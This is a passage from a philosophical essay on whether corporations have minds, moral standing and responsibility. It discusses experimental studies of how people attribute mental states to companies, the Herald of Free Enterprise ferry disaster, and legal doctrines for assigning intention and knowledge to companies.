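The last step is the weakest. Leffler points out that the other side has risks too, since companies with rights against us could do a lot of damage. He also thinks that being very different from us is evidence that something lacks experiences, as it is with rocks. The earlier steps are harder for realists to dismiss. A functionalist who says a company literally has desires needs to explain why frustrating them doesn't matter at all.

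List and Pettit claimed in 2011 that group agents have a lower moral standing than individuals, but List says they didn't fully defend the claim. He argues that the difference makes sense if group agents lack experience. A company can have goals, and the law can give it rights when that is good for people, but nothing is good or bad from the company's own point of view in the way that pain is bad for a dog. This defence depends on the claim that companies have no experiences, and it assumes that experience is what matters morally.

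Leffler tries to avoid relying on a theory of consciousness. He defines a standard agent as one with the same kind of psychology as human beings, and argues from our moral convictions:

1. We owe standard agents an important kind of moral concern.
2. We do not owe corporations that kind of concern.
3. So corporations are not standard agents.

To support the second premise, Leffler notes that we don't think corporations should vote. He also imagines a president who has to settle a wage dispute. The workers want a 5 per cent rise, and the companies that employ them want to invest the money. Both outcomes would satisfy desires equally, and nothing else important depends on the choice. Leffler thinks it obvious that the president should favour the workers. His third example is that it would be monstrous to kill a man as punishment for driving a gas-guzzling car and spreading falsehoods about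 the climate, but we might well close a coal company that did the same amount of harm.

Silver's view suggests a reply to the third example. Companies may not value survival as we do, and might care more about the security of their assets or returns to shareholders. A company that exists to make money for its owners could achieve its aim by letting a buyer break it up. Leffler insists that we treat companies worse than people, not just differently. But closing a company is worse for it only if it has an interest in continuing, and some companies may not. The wage dispute is better evidence, because there Leffler stipulates that the desires on both sides are equally satisfied. Even so, his conclusion is modest, since few realists think that a company has a human kind of psychology.

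Like List, Leffler attributes the difference to corporations' lack of experience, but he allows that they may have a status of their own. Something is "respectable" if its claims limit what we may do to it in our own interests. It is merely "notable" if we should take some notice of it but our interests determine how. For example, we might preserve a famous company as we preserve an old building, or let it fail and put its products in a museum. Being notable is a weak status, since Leffler suggests that even used crisp packets might have it.

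Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener argued in 2021 that we can owe organisations some things, such as keeping our promises to them, but that organisations have no weighty right to life. According to Leffler, they explain that group agency is valuable because people have an interest in taking part in it, and it makes possible more complex and sophisticated actions than individuals can perform. Leffler objects that complexity isn't valuable in itself. The objection seems fair, though people can value building a hospital or running an orchestra together without valuing complexity for its own sake. It is less clear why this value would mean that we owe something to the organisation instead of to the people in it.

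### A company with nobody left in it

Suppose several doctors set up a non-profit company to develop a treatment for a rare disease. Years later all its members have died or resigned, and its last employee has retired. It still has a charter, money in the bank and the results of an unfinished trial. A court can either dissolve it and give everything to a hospital that would continue the research equally well, or appoint new directors to carry on.

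Silver need not object to dissolving the company, even though its mission is unfinished. His argument is addressed to people who think the company is an agent, and by now it isn't one. Nobody is adjusting what the company does in order to find a treatment, so on a functionalist view it no longer has that goal, and the charter only records that it once did. Schwitzgebel's argument wouldn't support an objection either, because it depends on people exchanging information and no one is doing that here.

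The views differ on what the court should consider if it has to decide a month earlier, while the last employee is still running the trial. She plans to leave soon and doesn't mind what happens afterwards. If the company is still an agent, Silver should say that its goal deserves at least some weight for the company's own sake, even though the patients would do just as well with the hospital. On List's view, the court need only consider the patients, the employee and anyone else the decision affects. Leffler could let the court consider the company's history, but only as far as human interests make that worthwhile. For Lovett and Riedener, the number of people taking part would presumably matter, so having only one employee left would weaken the company's claim.

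Promises complicate the decision. If the company told patients in the trial that it would send them their results, they can still ask the court to make sure someone sends them, even though no one now intends to. A donor may also have promised the company money for its next trial. If he owed this to the company itself, as Lovett and Riedener would allow, nobody there can now release him from the promise or complain if he breaks it.

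## Do people treat organisations as having minds?

Several arguments about what people owe an organisation rely on what seems obvious, as when Leffler says the president should side with the workers. Gilbert and Flanagan point out that in ordinary speech people ascribe beliefs and decisions to groups all the time. Since about 2008, psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on what people outside this debate are willing to say about companies, and what they mean by it.

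### Believing and feeling

Most people seem comfortable talking as though corporations have thoughts and desires, although Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court wrote in a 2010 dissent that they have "no thoughts, no desires". In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate ten sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). The five sentences about what Acme believed, wanted, knew, intended or had decided received average ratings of 5.2 to 6.6. The five about experiences, such as joy and pain, received average ratings of 2.1 to 4.7.

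Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, repeated this study with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They also asked another 22 to rate sentences about things that Acme did. Half of each list gave these results:

| Acme's state of mind | Mean | Acme's behaviour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| intends to release a new product | 6.5 | is building a new factory | 6.7 |
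| believes its profit margin will rise | 5.8 | is suing GenCorp | 6.2 |
| is experiencing a sudden urge to advertise online | 4.0 | has insomnia | 2.0 |
| is experiencing great joy | 2.9 | is walking the dog | 1.7 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 | is eating a burrito | 1.2 |

People were again more willing to say that a company believes something than that it feels something, but there is more than one possible explanation. Knobe and Prinz thought that ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness and don't apply it to companies because of what companies are made of. Sytsma and Machery suggest that people find the idea of a company in pain odd for much the same reason as the idea of a company eating a burrito. A company can't do what people expect of something in pain, such as wince or cry out.

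Knobe and Prinz also described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain, and asked people whether it could feel happy or sad. The average answer was 5.6 out of 7, against 1.8 for Acme. They inferred that people will attribute feelings to something very unlike a human body, but not to something composed of other agents. Sytsma and Machery reply that the chair behaves like an individual, so people can easily imagine it acting happy. If they are right, people may deny feelings to companies on roughly functionalist grounds, without any view about what sort of material can be conscious.

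In a study published in 2010, the philosophers Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that people in both the United States and Hong Kong were less willing to ascribe experiences to groups than to individuals, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong. Leffler suggests that we might reject a theory of consciousness because it implies that corporations are conscious. If the sense that corporate consciousness is absurd depends partly on where someone grew up, it is weaker evidence against the theory.

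### Regretting and feeling regret

Knobe and Prinz also tried to isolate the effect of the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored only 2.8. They concluded that people will ascribe regret to a company as long as nobody implies that it feels the regret. However, the first sentence also mentions what Acme regrets, and the second doesn't. Sytsma and Machery therefore moved the extra words to the sentences with "feeling". These are the averages from the two studies, for regret and for being upset:

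| Wording | Regret | Upset | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| no "feeling", cause mentioned | 6.1 | 5.3 | original |
| "feeling", cause mentioned | 3.9 | 3.9 | retest |
| no "feeling", no cause | 3.2 | 3.0 | retest |
| "feeling", no cause | 2.8 | 1.9 | original |

In the retest, the sentences with "feeling" scored slightly higher than those without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Sytsma and Machery took this to support their view that the extra words had produced the original result. But the four rows together suggest that both changes matter, because among sentences that mention the cause, those with "feeling" scored 2.2 points lower for regret and 1.4 lower for being upset. This comparison is rough because the rows come from different groups of people, and "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a sentence. Testing all four versions in one experiment would be better.

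A longer context can also make a strange sentence more acceptable. Sytsma and Machery gave 48 students a story in which a stockbroker defines depression as slowing down in a bad situation, which gives time to reflect on mistakes. He explains that when Acme runs short of cash, its departments stop their projects and reflect in this way. He then advises investors to wait, because Acme "is depressed" or, in the other version, "is feeling depressed". The average ratings were 4.1 and 4.0, whereas "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" had scored 1.9 without a story. The word "feeling" made no detectable difference, though the experiment had only about a three in four chance of detecting even a large difference. Adam Arico's *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects* (2010) also examined how context changes what people will say about a group's mental states.

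The ratings of sentences about Acme measure how natural the sentences sound, not whether people think they are literally true. Searle's sentence about the thirsty lawn would probably get high ratings for naturalness too. To learn what people think about companies, researchers also have to find out what people mean when they say a company wants or regrets something.

### The company or the people in it?

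People who say that a company has a mental state may be talking about its staff. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, argue that people generally understand such sentences as ascribing the state to various members. If so, the low ratings for joy and pain don't show whether people think a company itself can feel. People do read some sentences this way. Earlier research found that if every member of a fraternity gets drunk, and each does so as a member, people tend to agree that the fraternity got drunk.

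Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, looked for cases in which the distributive reading fails. They recruited 116 people, mostly students, outside a dining hall at Yale, and gave each of them eight short stories. In one, a community association has to choose music for an event. Some members want punk and others want classical, and each side dislikes the other's choice, so the association settles on classic rock. In another, an organisation builds a space shuttle, but each member works on only one part.

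After each story, a third of the participants said whether the group had a certain attitude or piece of knowledge, such as preferring classic rock to every other kind of music. Another third said whether any member had it, and the rest said whether each member did. For stories like these two, people agreed significantly more when the question was about the group, and their average answer to that question was clearly on the "yes" side of the scale. The pattern was reversed for the other four stories. In one of them, the members of a group that campaigns against the death penalty also set up a history society with the same membership. People were much more willing to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the history society did.

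This is a serious problem for Quinton's view that statements about a group's attitudes are about all or most of its members. People will apparently say that an association prefers something none of its members prefers, which is close to what realists say about the employees and the pay sacrifice. The problem is less serious for more elaborate deflationary accounts. The association's members did choose classic rock together, as a compromise, and someone could call that choice the association's preference without supposing a further mind. Likewise, the shuttle builders know between them how to build the shuttle.

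Michael and Szigeti, in *The Group Knobe Effect* (2018), tested the distributive reading using a well-known pattern in judgments about individuals. In a story by Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme without caring about its effect on the environment. If the programme harms the environment, most people say that he harmed it intentionally, but if it helps the environment, most say that he did not help it intentionally. Michael and Szigeti found the same asymmetry for groups, even when the intentions, blame and praise belonged to the group as a whole rather than to its individual members. They conclude that ordinary people are collectivists about group intentions.

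The two sets of findings are compatible if people can mean different things when they talk about an organisation. "The fraternity got drunk" has to be about its members, since a fraternity has no body, but people can judge that an association prefers classic rock from what it chose.

### A trade-off between groups and members

Adam Waytz and Liane Young found in 2012 that the more people thought a group had a mind of its own, the less they tended to think its average member had one. They asked 24 people how far 20 groups, including the US Marine Corps, McDonald's and all Facebook users, had minds of their own, and then how far the average member did. Across the groups, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.60. It was −0.71 in a second study, in which 18 people rated 20 other groups. These samples are small, but the pattern also appeared in two experiments that varied how cohesive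 a group seemed. If people thought about a group's mind by thinking about its members' minds, one might expect a positive correlation instead.

In the first study, 62 people read about student clubs. Some read that everyone in a drama club came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, and lived in the same house, while others read that its members came from all over the world and lived all over the city. On a scale from 1 to 7, the close-knit clubs scored 4.48 for having a mind and their average members 5.43. The loose-knit clubs scored 3.15 and their average members 6.05. In the last study, 25 people watched animations of fish. A school that swam in formation scored 4.72 and its average fish 2.52, while a disorderly school scored 3.36 and its average fish 5.16.

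One explanation is that people have a limited amount of mind to attribute, so they attribute less to a group's members when they attribute more to the group. Another is that people who have found one mind to explain what a group does lose interest in looking for others. But "having a mind of one's own" also means thinking independently. People may simply have thought the housemates from Ypsilanti sounded conformist, without denying that they have beliefs and feelings.

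People held the average member of a close-knit club more responsible for what the club did (4.49) than the average member of a loose-knit one (3.38). Attributing more mind to a club did not lead them to excuse its members.

*The paradox of group mind* explains the trade-off by what observers focus on. On this account, "people in a group" seem to have more mind than "a group of people", although both phrases can describe the same individuals, because the first draws attention to the people. Observers may therefore react differently to a company that calls itself "the people of Acme" than to one that calls itself Acme Corporation.

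### Companies in the scanner

Jenkins and colleagues also scanned the brains of 19 people while they read 180 short statements. Some were about an individual, such as George Hailwood, who "was sure that rutabaga production was going down". Others said the same of a company, such as United Food Corp., and the rest did not mention anyone's state of mind. They examined three brain regions that are usually active when people think about what others believe or want. All three responded more to the statements about individuals and companies than to the neutral ones, and none showed a significant difference between individuals and companies.

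The participants then predicted what Hailwood or the company would do in various situations, such as whether United Food Corp. would recall asparagus that might be contaminated or cover up the incident. These questions contained no words such as "thinks" or "wants", but individuals and companies again did not differ significantly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?* describes another scanning study from 2014, by Plitt, Savjani and Eagleman, which also suggested that the brain processes companies much as it does people.

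With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Jenkins and colleagues also accept that participants may have been thinking about United Food's managers, though none of the statements mentioned any. Activity in these regions also does not show that someone takes a mind to be real, because the researchers located the regions by having participants read made-up stories, including one about a character called Sarah who is wrong about where her shoes are. If people follow a useful fiction about a company with the same abilities they use for any other story, these results are what we would expect under Moen's fictionalism.

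### Anger without sympathy

People's reluctance to attribute feelings to companies also affects their moral reactions. In the four experiments of *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014), Rai and Diermeier found that people thought companies could have intentions but could not feel pain. People got angry at companies that were the villains of a story but felt no sympathy for companies that were the victims. The differences in sympathy were statistically explained by how much people thought the victim could feel. The gap was smaller among senior executives, and when Rai and Diermeier presented Google in a more human way.

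This resembles List's view that a company can be an agent without anything being good or bad from its own point of view. It suggests that many people already think about companies in roughly his way, though it doesn't show that he is right. Thinking this way can also leave people dissatisfied when a company is punished. According to *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*, people often want wrongdoers to suffer, and a company doesn't seem able to. In the paper's account, a chief executive can reduce this dissatisfaction by making the company seem more capable of feeling.

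For "Corporate insecthood" (2022), Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan had people compare organisations with objects, plants and animals on a scale of personhood with human beings at the top. They found that people considered the average corporation "about as similar to a person as an ant" (quoted in Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person*). Harper's Magazine (2022) reported that Microsoft came out level with a microbe, Walmart with a tree and Johnson & Johnson with a shark.

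These judgments seem to be about more than mental capacities. People readily say that a company intends to release a product, but they would not say this of a microbe. Nothing obvious about Johnson & Johnson's thinking explains why it should be matched with a shark and Pfizer with a houseplant. How similar an organisation seems to a person probably also depends on how much people like or trust it.

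Most of the experiments on feelings used profit-making companies, which people may associate more with calculation than with emotion, so the results may not hold for other organisations. On Strohminger and Jordan's scale, Doctors Without Borders scored the same as a dolphin, and Teach For America, which places teachers in poor districts, scored the same as an elephant. But the American Civil Liberties Union, another non-profit, scored the same as a corpse.

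### How far ordinary opinion can settle the dispute

Ludwig's account is partly about what sentences mean, so evidence about how people use them is relevant. His analysis should at least agree with competent speakers about which sentences are true. But he need not claim that people have shareholders in mind when they talk about a company. Someone can correctly say that the average family has 1.8 children without being able to explain how averages work.

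The existing experiments don't test this very well, because a realist and a follower of Ludwig could both accept nearly all the answers that people gave. It would be more useful to ask people which of two companies intends to close a plant. At the first, the directors have validly resolved to close it, but nobody has acted on the resolution and the managers keep investing there. At the second, nobody with authority has decided anything, but the staff steadily run the plant down, find ways round every obstacle and turn away new orders. Choosing the first company would fit better with an account that relies on what authorised people do on the company's behalf, while choosing the second would fit better with a functionalist account.

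Even a clear result would not show whether either company has a mind. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most of them described the shapes as characters who chased and fought one another. People can attribute intentions to a company just as readily and just as wrongly. An interpretivist such as Tollefsen would learn more from a test of prediction. Researchers could ask one group of analysts to forecast a manufacturer's next moves by treating it as a single agent, ask another group to do so by studying its managers one by one, and compare how often each group was right.

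## Can an organisation be held responsible for breaking a commitment?

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. According to the British government's summary of the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 193 people died. Most of them were passengers. The company had undertaken to carry them safely to Dover, and it broke that commitment although nobody in the company had decided to.

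The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure someone had closed them, but he left the car deck too early. The bosun was one of the last people there and didn't think the doors were his responsibility. The captain couldn't see them from the bridge. He sailed because nobody had reported a problem, which under the company's system meant that all was well.

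Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, also examined what happened on shore. Another of the company's ships had sailed with its doors open in 1983. Several captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers dismissed the idea, and one remarked that the company already paid someone to close the doors. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted lights to the sister ships. Francis Kean, writing in the trade magazine *Personnel Today*, quotes Sheen's conclusion: "From top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness."

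Prosecutors charged the company and seven people, from the assistant bosun to former senior managers, with manslaughter. The judge rejected the company's argument that only a human being could commit this crime, but the trial collapsed in October 1990 after 27 days. The prosecution had to show that the risk of sailing with open doors was "obvious". Under English law, the company could be guilty only if somebody senior enough to be identified with it was guilty too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, the judge found that none of the accused had seen the danger as obvious before the disaster. He told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, including the captain, and the prosecution dropped the charges against the other two.

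### A gap in the blame

A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for more blame than the individuals involved deserve. List and Pettit use the *Herald* as an example. Several people made mistakes, and Sheen suspended the captain's and the chief officer's certificates. But falling asleep or trusting a colleague is an ordinary failing, and blaming each person for his own part seems to leave out how badly the company was run. Pettit thinks we should blame the company as well. Otherwise, he argues, people could escape blame by organising themselves so that none of them is ever seriously at fault.

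The collapse of the trial does not prove a gap in responsibility. The judge had to decide whether the risk was obvious to particular people. A director who never asks how his company keeps its ships safe may deserve serious moral blame for not asking, even if the danger never occurred to him. An individualist can therefore say that the law let the directors off too lightly, without accepting that any blame was left over for the company. The blame also does not have to match the number of deaths, since a small lapse can have terrible results through bad luck.

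The discursive dilemma produces a clearer gap. Suppose three ferry managers agree that the company can do without warning lights if its crews are reliable, its reporting system is adequate, and lights often fail. Each manager doubts a different one of these claims, so each thinks the company should fit the lights. But every claim passes two votes to one, so the company decides not to fit them. If the managers considered the evidence carefully and had good reason to trust the procedure, it is hard to blame any of them for the decision. One could still criticise them for not checking whether they agreed with the result, so even here the gap depends on what we can reasonably expect of them.

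Responsibility doesn't always involve blame. If the kettle manufacturer promises a customer an investigation and then loses her file, it owes her an apology, and perhaps compensation, even if no one was careless. Courts usually award damages for breach of contract without asking why the company broke it. This kind of responsibility requires less than blame does. An organisation only has to be able to have obligations, and even a dead person's estate can have those.

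### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent faces a choice that matters morally, because it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It can understand the options and has access to the evidence it needs to judge them.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

The ferry company met the first condition because it had to decide how crews would check the doors and whether to fit lights, and people's lives depended on those decisions.

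Pettit's second condition is that a group must be able to make judgments about what is right or valuable, as well as about facts. Its members can give it this ability by raising such matters under its procedures, just as they raise questions of cost. The captains did this when they made their requests. The company had the evidence of the 1983 incident and managers who could have taken it to the board. Nobody at the company had overall responsibility for safety, but Pettit requires only the capacity to judge, and someone who fails to think about a danger may still have been capable of thinking about it.

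Control is harder to establish, because the people who might have closed the doors controlled their own actions. Pettit answers with an example he developed with Frank Jackson. If water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, some particular molecule cracks it, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can assign duties and checks so that somebody will close the doors, whoever is on duty. The company then controls whether anyone closes the doors, even though the individual controls how he closes them.

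On the *Herald* the company had not arranged this, which is why one man's sleep mattered so much. If the bosun's duties had included closing any doors he found open, the ship would probably have sailed safely. Pettit holds that the company had control because it could have made that arrangement. An individualist will reply that the directors could have made it, and that the company's control consists only in this. The flask example shows that control by a company is compatible with control by its members, but it does not refute the individualist, since a description of all the molecules would also explain the crack.

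### Could the company have done otherwise?

Many people think that blame also requires free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out three conditions, which he also extends to group agents:

- **Intentional agency:** the agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action it could take.
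- **Causal control:** its own beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

These conditions don't require an agent to break the laws of nature or to have chosen its own character. List points out that judges can distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker without demanding either. He also discusses Martin Luther's supposed remark that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have withdrawn the criticism but was not prepared to give up his values. A company with a strict policy against bribery might likewise say that it can't pay an official, although it has that option.

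When we explain a company's behaviour by what it wants and believes, we normally assume that it has options. The causal condition then concerns what would have happened if the company's intentions had been different. If the ferry company had been determined to check every ship's doors, somebody would probably have checked them on 6 March, even with a different crew. If the chief officer alone had been more careful, the *Herald* might have reached Dover, but the next crew could have made the same mistake.

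However, List's conditions fit deliberate actions better than negligence. The ferry company did not intend to sail with the doors open, so no such intention could have caused the sinking. His conditions can help show that the company was the kind of agent we can blame. To blame it for this disaster, we also have to say that it should have had a different intention, and that this intention would have made a difference.

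Hess argues that corporations can act freely by the standards of compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if earlier events caused it. Björnsson and Hess add that a company like Acme can revise its commitments for moral reasons. They reply to the objection that Acme's members really control it by comparing the company to a person. Events in a person's brain influence all her choices, but she keeps control as long as her own commitments largely shape that influence. Similarly, members can influence Acme without undermining its control if its commitments largely shape what they do.

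Awkwardly, this condition may partly excuse badly run companies. Suppose a shipping company's officers routinely ignore its safety rules. The rules then don't shape what the officers do, so the company seems to have less control over them, and perhaps less responsibility, than a company with obedient officers. We could still blame the first company for letting its rules lose their force, much as we blame a drunk driver for getting drunk, but only if it was once able to enforce them.

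### Velasquez on bodies and bystanders

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez denies that a company can ever be to blame. In a 1983 paper he argued that people are morally responsible for an act only if it originates in them, meaning that they formed the intention and carried it out through bodily movements under their direct control. A company has no body, so what we call its acts are movements that its members make and directly control. He concluded that only those members can be to blame.

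Velasquez can accept the obvious reply that a general can be responsible for an attack without firing a shot, because the general used his own voice or hand to give the order. The ferry company could give orders only through some human being's voice or hand. A realist therefore has to reject Velasquez's requirement and say that arranging for other people to act can be a way of acting, even if a company also does the arranging through people. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on whether the company is an agent, so Velasquez's argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks it is.

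Velasquez also worried that blaming companies would let guilty individuals escape and punish innocent ones. The ferry case gives some support to the second worry, because the shipping group P&O had bought the company only weeks before the disaster, and a heavy fine would have fallen on shareholders who had played no part in the decisions Sheen criticised. But a punishment can harm people who aren't themselves being punished, as when a court jails a parent and the children suffer.

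List and Pettit think we can hold a company responsible and still hold its members responsible for what they did. The 1990 trial shows the danger of requiring a guilty individual before a company can be guilty, because the failure to convict the individuals also protected the company.

### Can a company feel guilty enough?

Another objection to corporate blame comes from a tradition that began with P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson drew attention to reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, which are our responses to how people treat one another. Someone who blames another person angrily wants her to see what she did wrong and to feel guilty about it. If a company can't feel guilty, blaming it might be pointless.

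Björnsson and Hess reply by separating what guilt does from how it feels. A guilty person believes she is to blame and pays attention to the wrong she did. She is ready to accept criticism, compensate the victim and change her ways. At least part of this response is direct, not just a way to improve her reputation. They argue that if a company can have states that play these roles, it has what moral agency requires, even if it never feels anything.

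They illustrate this with Acme. A rival publishes evidence that Acme's new production line has polluted a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and prepares to clean up the river. Some employees become more careful without deciding to. None of them has to believe that Acme did anything wrong.

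Much of this could be public relations, especially since Acme publicises its donations. Björnsson and Hess answer that Acme may have a standing policy of compensating people it harms, one that applies whether or not compensation is good for business. Acme may have adopted the policy to protect its image. But human guilt may also have evolved because it helped our ancestors stay on good terms with others, and that doesn't mean people who feel guilt are calculating its benefits. A good test would be whether Acme still paid when its victims had no idea who had harmed them.

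Guilt also hurts, and people who are angry with a wrongdoer may want it to hurt. Björnsson and Hess deny that moral agency requires this pain, but they suggest that Acme could undergo something similar. If Acme gives more weight to the environment, its new values will conflict with old habits and plans, which will disrupt its work, and it has reason to want that to end. This may explain why reforming a company is expensive, but people who want the company to suffer are unlikely to accept a difficult reorganisation as suffering.

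LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, objects that functional guilt leaves out what guilt means to the victim. His example is James Murphy, an American prisoner of war whom a Mitsubishi company forced to work in a copper mine in 1944 and 1945. Many of the prisoners there died of pneumonia. When a Japanese ambassador gave a general apology to victims of the war in 2009, Murphy and others turned their backs and left. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy in Los Angeles, described what the company had done to the prisoners, and bowed to him. Murphy accepted their apology and said he had not expected them to put so much feeling into it.

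LeBar thinks the executives' emotion was essential, because it showed Murphy that they understood what had happened from his point of view. A policy of issuing apologies could not have done this. He also doubts that companies can have a functional equivalent of the indignation people feel at wrongs done to strangers. The indignation that Björnsson and Hess describe is a company's response to a threat from a competitor.

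LeBar leaves open the possibility that companies can be blamed. He develops a suggestion by French, whose rules for turning members' acts into corporate acts might also cover members' feelings. Mitsubishi authorised the seven executives to apologise on its behalf, so their remorse could count as Mitsubishi's. Without that authority, it would have been odd for them to express remorse for things that happened long before they joined.

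This explains the meeting well, but it makes corporate remorse depend on people feeling it. If all seven executives had been pretending, LeBar would presumably have to say that Mitsubishi felt no remorse, however much it paid or reformed. Björnsson and Hess could say it did have the kind of guilt that matters. Murphy's reaction also seems better evidence of what makes an apology satisfying than of who deserves blame. A person too proud to show remorse can still have done wrong, and Mitsubishi had wronged Murphy whether or not anyone bowed to him.

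### Whose mind do courts examine?

Many serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Courts have therefore had to find a way to attribute these states to companies, regardless of whether companies have minds.

English law has mainly held companies responsible by identifying them with their "directing mind", the people at the top. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (House of Lords, 1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but the reduced packets ran out and an assistant put out ordinary ones. The manager didn't notice, and a customer had to pay the full price. Tesco could escape conviction if it had taken proper care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The Lords decided that the manager counted as another person, even though he worked for Tesco, because he was not senior enough for his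 failings to be Tesco's own. *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, an article on corporate manslaughter, describes the rule as requiring fault in someone who represents the company's "controlling mind".

This rule favours large companies, because the people at the top are less likely to know what is happening below. In 1994 a court convicted a small firm, OLL, of manslaughter after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip. OLL was practically a one-man business, so its managing director's guilt was enough to convict the firm. The ferry company had directors, managers ashore and officers at sea, and prosecutors could not find anyone sufficiently senior whose own guilt was enough to convict the company.

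In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than this by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount, and the bank did not report it. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and others knew other parts, the bank knew them all. The court approved this instruction because a company could otherwise avoid knowing things by dividing up its work.

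For the ferry company, this method would add the captains' knowledge that a ship had sailed with its doors open to the managers' knowledge that crews reported only problems. English courts refused to combine knowledge like this in the ferry case, and again after a fatal train crash at Southall in 1997.

There is also a philosophical reason to be cautious about treating employees' combined knowledge as the company's. If nobody ever put the pieces together, the combined knowledge did not guide anything the company did. It resembles what List calls an aggregate attitude, an observer's summary of separate people, more than a belief of the company. Several later American courts have also refused to combine employees' states of mind to establish an intention to deceive, because separate pieces of innocent knowledge do not amount to a dishonest purpose.

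Under section 12.3 of the Australian Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove that a company had the intention, knowledge or recklessness required for a federal crime by showing that it authorised or permitted the crime. They can do this by showing that the board or a senior manager was at fault. They can also show that the company had a culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to breaking the law, or that it failed to maintain one that required compliance. "Culture" here includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices in the whole company or the relevant part of it.

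The Code's approach seems well suited to a company that is sloppy at every level, although prosecutors have rarely used it. But failing to maintain a good culture isn't the same as intending a crime, just as a parent who doesn't teach a child to be honest doesn't intend the child to steal. When the Code treats such a failure as showing the company's intention, that is a rule about liability, not a finding about what the company was trying to do.

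Britain still holds companies criminally responsible through a guilty individual, but has widened the range of individuals who count. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager need not be a director, but must play a significant part in running a substantial part of the business or in deciding how it is run. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* notes that the government introduced legislation informed by some of the options for reform in an earlier paper. Later legislation extends the senior manager rule beyond economic crime.

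Britain had already adopted a different solution for deaths. Roper (2022) explains that before 2008 there was no specific offence of corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors could use health and safety law, but critics thought such convictions did not reflect the seriousness of what the company had done. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and falls far below what one could reasonably expect. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the failure, but no individual has to be guilty of manslaughter, which would have removed the main obstacle to convicting the ferry company. The offence depends on how the organisation behaved, so a court can convict without attributing an intention to it.

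In her theory of systems intentionality, the Australian legal scholar Elise Bant proposes that courts find a company's intentions in its systems, meaning its methods, policies and practices. Suppose a bank's software charges fees to customers who have died. A single charge could be a mistake, but if the bank hears about the problem and keeps the software running for years, it is hard to believe the charges are accidental. On Bant's account, the system shows what the bank intends, even if the programmers have left and no manager ever decided to charge dead customers.

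The High Court of Australia considered such a system in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College recruited students through agents, and government loans covered their fees. The college used to phone new students to check that they understood what they were signing up for, and it withdrew those who had not started work before they became liable for the loan. In 2015, when enrolments were falling, it dropped both safeguards, and many people ended up with debts for courses they never took part in. The court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, and some of the judges drew on Bant's idea.

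The decision gives only limited support to the idea that a company has a mind of its own. A company can act unconscionably under Australian consumer law without intending to harm anyone, so the case did not depend on finding such an intention. The court also held a senior executive, Blake Wills, liable for his part in the scheme, because he knew of the risks when the college removed the safeguards. The case therefore doesn't show a company knowing or wanting something that nobody in it did.

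Bant's method would also give a mixed answer about the ferry company. A manager had told officers to aim to leave Zeebrugge fifteen minutes early, and the company took silence to mean that the doors were shut. This system suggests that the company intended quick departures and accepted weak checks, but not that it intended its ships to sail with open doors, since the system would not have produced that result if everyone had done their job.

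The methods differ in whether they allow a company to have a state of mind that no individual had:

| Method | What courts rely on | Can the company's state of mind be one that no individual had? |
|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | the mind of someone at the top | no |
| Senior managers | a crime by a senior manager | no |
| Pooled knowledge | what several employees knew | yes for knowledge, but usually not for intention |
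| Corporate culture | attitudes and practices in the company | yes |
| Systems intentionality | systems the company adopts and keeps | yes |

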